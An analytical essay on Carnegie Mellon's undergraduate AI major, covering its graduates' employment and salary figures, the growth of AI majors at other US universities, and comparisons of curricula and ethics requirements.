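Carnegie Mellon's AI major was the first in the United States, with one possible exception in Arizona, and dozens of universities have since started their own. People who call it a model for other universities may mean this, or they may mean that the others copied its design, but there is little sign that they did.

### The press in 2018

Most early coverage repeated the university's announcement. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon to Offer Undergrad AI Degrees* (2018) reported the university's claim to be first and quoted Moore on the shortage of specialists. Fox Business' *Carnegie Mellon offers new artificial intelligence major* carried the Associated Press story about tracks and majors. ITPro thought the program looked suitably rigorous.

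MIT Technology Review, writing before the major had any students, approved of its planned focus on ethics, which it expected to help train developers who build systems "with people in mind." It doubted that a bachelor's degree would be enough for work on the most advanced AI. Simmons might not have disagreed, since he presented the degree partly as preparation for graduate work. The magazine added that plenty of companies needed employees who understood machine learning.

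### What happened to the graduates

The major filled quickly, growing from 18 students to 96 by May 2020, according to Spice. The planned maximum was 100. Simmons said at the time that many students were still hesitant "until they've seen the results." *Artificial Intelligence Degree Prioritizes Math Skills* (Blake, 2026) puts current enrollment at 120 but gives no source. If that number is right, the program has grown only modestly since 2020.

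Ojha, one of the first two graduates, became a motion planning and controls engineer at Nuro, a Silicon Valley company whose self-driving vehicles deliver food and groceries. Litzenberger went to work on Agot, the restaurant company, and had already hired another AI major as an intern. Ojha told Spice that he probably would not have had the skills for Nuro without his robotics courses. But he might have taken some of those courses as a computer science major with the robotics minor he first planned.

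For later graduates, the best evidence is a pair of numbers on Carnegie Mellon University's admissions page for the AI major. Six months after graduation, 97 percent of the class of 2023 had a job or were in graduate school, and the average salary was $147,250. Blake attributes the 97 percent to the whole School of Computer Science. The school's other admissions pages, including Carnegie Mellon University's *Computer Science* and Carnegie Mellon University's *Robotics*, make it possible to check:

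| Graduates | Class | Employed or in graduate school | Average salary |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI majors | 2023 | 97% | $147,250 |
| Computer science majors | 2023 | 96% | $150,484 |
| Students with robotics as a second major | 2022–2023 | 97% | $112,575 |
| Whole School of Computer Science | 2025 | 97% | $156,396 |

The AI page evidently describes only AI majors, not the whole school, because the computer science page has different figures for the same year. The two groups are easy to confuse because Carnegie Mellon also reports 97 percent for the school's class of 2025.

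AI majors earned $3,234 less than computer science majors, a difference of about 2 percent, which is too small to mean much. Carnegie Mellon University's *Salaries & Destination Outcomes* describes the survey of graduates that produced these figures, but the admissions pages do not give the number who answered. The AI group must also be small. Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees Granted Academic Year 2023-24* lists 281 bachelor's degrees for the school, 218 of them in computer science. AI is not listed separately and probably falls among the 46 "interdisciplinary" degrees, because no department owns the major. In a class of 35, one graduate accounts for almost three percentage points of the employment rate. If one of them earned $250,000 instead of $150,000, the average salary would rise by nearly $2,900, which is most of the gap with computer science.

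A much larger group would still not show what the degree adds. In 2024 Carnegie Mellon University accepted 11.7 percent of its 33,941 applicants. Admitted students tend to be very able and well prepared, and many employers would want them whatever they studied. Their salaries reflect their earlier ability, the university's name and its contacts with companies, as well as anything they learned in the AI major.

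Separating these causes would require knowing how the same students would have done with another degree. The closest comparison is with Carnegie Mellon's computer science majors, who went through the same admissions process and first year and did about as well in 2023. This suggests that choosing AI made little difference to early pay, but the two groups may have wanted different careers. For example, the computer science page, but not the AI page, lists the trading firm Jane Street among recent employers.

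The cap on enrollment could provide a better test. If the school ever had too many qualified applicants and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare the winners with the students who ended up in computer science. Any later difference between the groups would probably come from the degree.

### From five majors to 78

Simmons was right that other universities would follow, but they were slow to do so. The Star reports that only five schools offered AI majors in 2021, three years after Carnegie Mellon's began. By early 2026, universities were adding AI majors so quickly that researchers needed software to count them.

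Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), of Northeastern University's Center for Inclusive Computing, describe that software in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*. It searches for university websites and uses a language model to identify degrees and their required courses. About a third of the links it first found were wrong, so people checked them, and the team verified every program's label by hand before publishing its map. The team found 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April. *AI Degrees on the Rise* reports the center's newest total of 78 majors and 103 minors.

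The true number is probably higher. The April search covered 569 institutions that produce 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates, and it missed some new programs that were hard to find online. The number is clearly growing, but the exact rate is uncertain because the 2021 figure may rest on a different method. In The Banner, Carla Brodley, one of the Northeastern researchers, reports a 36 percent increase in AI majors between December and June.

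AI majors are still uncommon. The Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs*, found that 16 of 135 academic departments and schools had a bachelor's degree in AI and another 25 were planning one. Muzny and colleagues counted 118 AI concentrations and 73 majors. They suspect that concentrations spread faster because a department can add one to an existing degree, while a university can take a year or two to approve a new degree.

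That delay means universities must have planned most of the AI bachelor's degrees offered in 2023 before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found 19 US universities offering such degrees that year, with 104 graduates. But most of today's 78 majors came later, during a boom that would have drawn universities to the subject even without Carnegie Mellon's example. That example may still have made approval easier, since a dean could show a doubtful committee a program with several classes of employed graduates.

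Universities were also losing computer science students, which gave them a reason to act that had nothing to do with Carnegie Mellon. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Computer science enrollment is plunging, but AI is taking over the rest* that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions fell 8.4 percent in the year to spring 2026. Hiring of entry-level software developers had slowed too, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026).

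AI majors seemed to offer a way to win students back. eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows* reports that MIT's AI major had almost 330 students, making it the university's second-largest after computer science. In the University of California system, computer science enrollment fell 6 percent in 2025. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* notes that San Diego was the only campus where it grew and the only one with an AI major, which drew about a fifth of the department's applications. One campus is weak evidence that the major caused the growth. The UCSD Guardian's *UCSD adds AI major* (2025) reports that the major admitted only first-year students that fall and rejected all transfers, including those from other computing majors.

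The University of North Dakota had partly defensive reasons for offering an AI program. Ryan Adams, the dean responsible for it, told The Star that it would be hard to attract attention later if people saw the university as "out of the game." Nearby North Dakota State told its state board that the region had very few AI degrees and predicted 60 students within five years.

### Did other universities copy the design?

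The clearest copy of Carnegie Mellon's degree is at its own campus in Qatar, which launched a Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Qatar News Agency's *CMU-Q Launches Landmark Bachelor's Degree in Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first of its kind in the country. The campus's press release, published by Al Bawaba as *Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar launches landmark bachelor’s degree in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the university worked with Qatar's education ministry to bring the degree there. Gulf Times' *Carnegie Mellon Qatar forging ahead with innovation and impact* presents it as the same program Carnegie Mellon introduced in the United States. The Qatar degree shows that the university thinks its design can work elsewhere, but it doesn't show that other universities agree.

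The requirements of later degrees are more useful for that. The table compares Carnegie Mellon's requirements with those in MIT's *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making (Course 6-4)*, Purdue University's *Artificial Intelligence Degree Requirements* and UC Santa Barbara's *Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence*.

| University | Mathematics | AI | Ethics | Human mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
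| Carnegie Mellon | Seven courses in mathematics and statistics | Three AI courses, plus others in areas such as machine learning, perception and language | One course | At least one course |
| MIT | Mathematics for computer science, linear algebra, probability or statistics | Five courses spread over data, models, decisions, computation and people, plus one in robotics, vision or language | One course from a list that includes technical subjects | Optional |
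| Purdue University | Multivariable calculus, linear algebra, probability, statistics | AI basics, machine learning, introductory AI, plus electives | One course | Two courses in psychology or neuroscience |
| UC Santa Barbara | Calculus, linear algebra, differential equations, probability and statistics, mathematics of AI | AI, machine learning, deep learning, language, vision | One course | None listed |

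Purdue's degree is the closest match to Carnegie Mellon's. Both combine a mathematical core with the study of the mind and a separate ethics course, but Purdue also requires two philosophy courses. UC Santa Barbara specifies more AI coursework than Carnegie Mellon and leaves out psychology. Its ethics course, which covers privacy, fairness and bias, is new.

MIT students can meet their ethics requirement without taking a separate ethics course. Dedicated courses such as Ethics of Computing count, but so do Introduction to Machine Learning and courses in computer vision and natural language. This approach is closer to Simmons's idea of teaching ethics inside technical subjects than to the stand-alone course that Carnegie Mellon made compulsory.

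These universities would probably require similar mathematics even if they had not influenced one another, because any degree in machine learning needs linear algebra and probability. A compulsory ethics course would be a better sign of Carnegie Mellon's influence, since a university can teach AI without one. Muzny and colleagues analyzed 66 AI majors and found that 92 percent required a general AI course and 77 percent required machine learning, but only 37.9 percent required a course in AI ethics. The last figure leaves out general ethics courses and ethics lessons inside technical courses, so it understates how many students encounter the subject.

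Some of the newer degrees have different aims. *AI Degrees on the Rise* describes a bachelor of arts at Drake University in Iowa that is for students interested in business and the humanities and requires only two mathematics classes. The University of Oklahoma's applied degree includes cloud computing and the routine work of releasing and running software. The University of Maryland has one degree for students who want to build AI systems and another on the ethical and social effects of AI.

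The University at Buffalo, where Simmons earned his first degree, moved further from Carnegie Mellon's design by launching seven degrees that pair AI with another field, such as economics, linguistics, geography or philosophy. The university cites "CS+X" degrees, which combine computer science with another subject, as its inspiration (University at Buffalo, 2026). The first group had 30 students, and by January 2026 the university had admitted nearly 200 more for the fall. While Carnegie Mellon's major gives specialists a broad view of AI, Buffalo's degrees are for people who expect to use AI in another profession.

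None of the universities in this comparison credits Carnegie Mellon as a model. This is weak evidence against its influence, since lists of required courses seldom explain where a degree came from, but Buffalo did discuss its influences and named a different one. The Daily Northwestern's *Faculty, students look ahead to the new AI major* (2026) comes closest to an acknowledgment. It mentions Carnegie Mellon and MIT as universities that had expanded their AI programs, and says Northwestern's new major joins that shift. The student newspaper made this comparison itself, and it was about the growth of AI programs rather than their curricula. About 60 students had filled out an interest form for the Northwestern major by then.

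### Glitz or substance?

Some university leaders are uneasy about the rush to offer AI degrees, including some who joined it. Andrew Armacost, president of the University of North Dakota, asked in The Star, "Is it glitz or is it substance?" His university had just finished a year with eight students in its new AI doctoral program. One doctoral student, Uzezi Olorunmola, expected AI to last but said, "We're basically the test subjects."

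Isbell worried about institutions that move into AI without a strong computer science degree behind them. The Northeastern data make this concern plausible. Among 118 small institutions, those with fewer than 25 computer science graduates a year, Muzny and colleagues found AI majors at 17. That is 14.4 percent, more than twice the rate at medium-sized institutions. A small department can teach well, but it may have only one or two AI specialists. The Star found administrators assuring trustees that a new AI degree would cost almost nothing because it used existing courses and staff. That may be sensible at a university with a strong department, but elsewhere it could mean that little has changed except the degree's name.

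A degree's new name can also come with real changes. Morgan State University in Baltimore adapted its AI major from one in cloud computing. Paul Wang, who teaches there, told The Banner that every AI and machine learning course will include hands-on projects, and that some of his students have interned at Google, JPMorgan and Bloomberg.

Lisa Meeden, a computer scientist at Swarthmore College who has spent 30 years studying how robots learn, told The Banner that AI is too narrow to be its own major and that students should major in computer science and take AI classes within it. She worries that AI majors will learn to use "the latest, greatest tool" without understanding what underlies it. This is a serious objection to a degree built around current products, but a weaker one to Carnegie Mellon's, which requires a lot of mathematics and computer science.

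Simmons expects employers to distinguish between AI programs. He told The Star that people hiring lawyers "know the difference between a Harvard law degree and some other law degree," and suggested that technology companies would likewise look to elite universities with a track record in AI. In Carnegie Mellon's *Outpacing the Nation*, Sean McGowan, who manages the university's relations with employers, says that recruiting teams are shrinking and companies are visiting fewer schools. Both men work for a university that would benefit from this, but the prediction is reasonable, because a company with little time to recruit will probably go first to places where it has hired successfully before.

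The comparison is better evidence for the value of a Carnegie Mellon degree than for the value of the AI major. If employers hire mainly for the university's reputation, its computer science graduates should do as well as its AI graduates, and the 2023 figures suggest that they do. This is also discouraging for most of the universities that later introduced AI degrees, because their students cannot rely on a famous name.

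Law degrees are also more standardized. American law schools have a common accreditor, and most of their graduates must pass a bar exam before they can practice. AI majors have no equivalent. Among the 66 that Muzny and colleagues analyzed, the required AI courses ranged from 3 credits to 42, or roughly from one course to fourteen. An employer who does not know the university will have to read the transcript to see how much AI a graduate studied.
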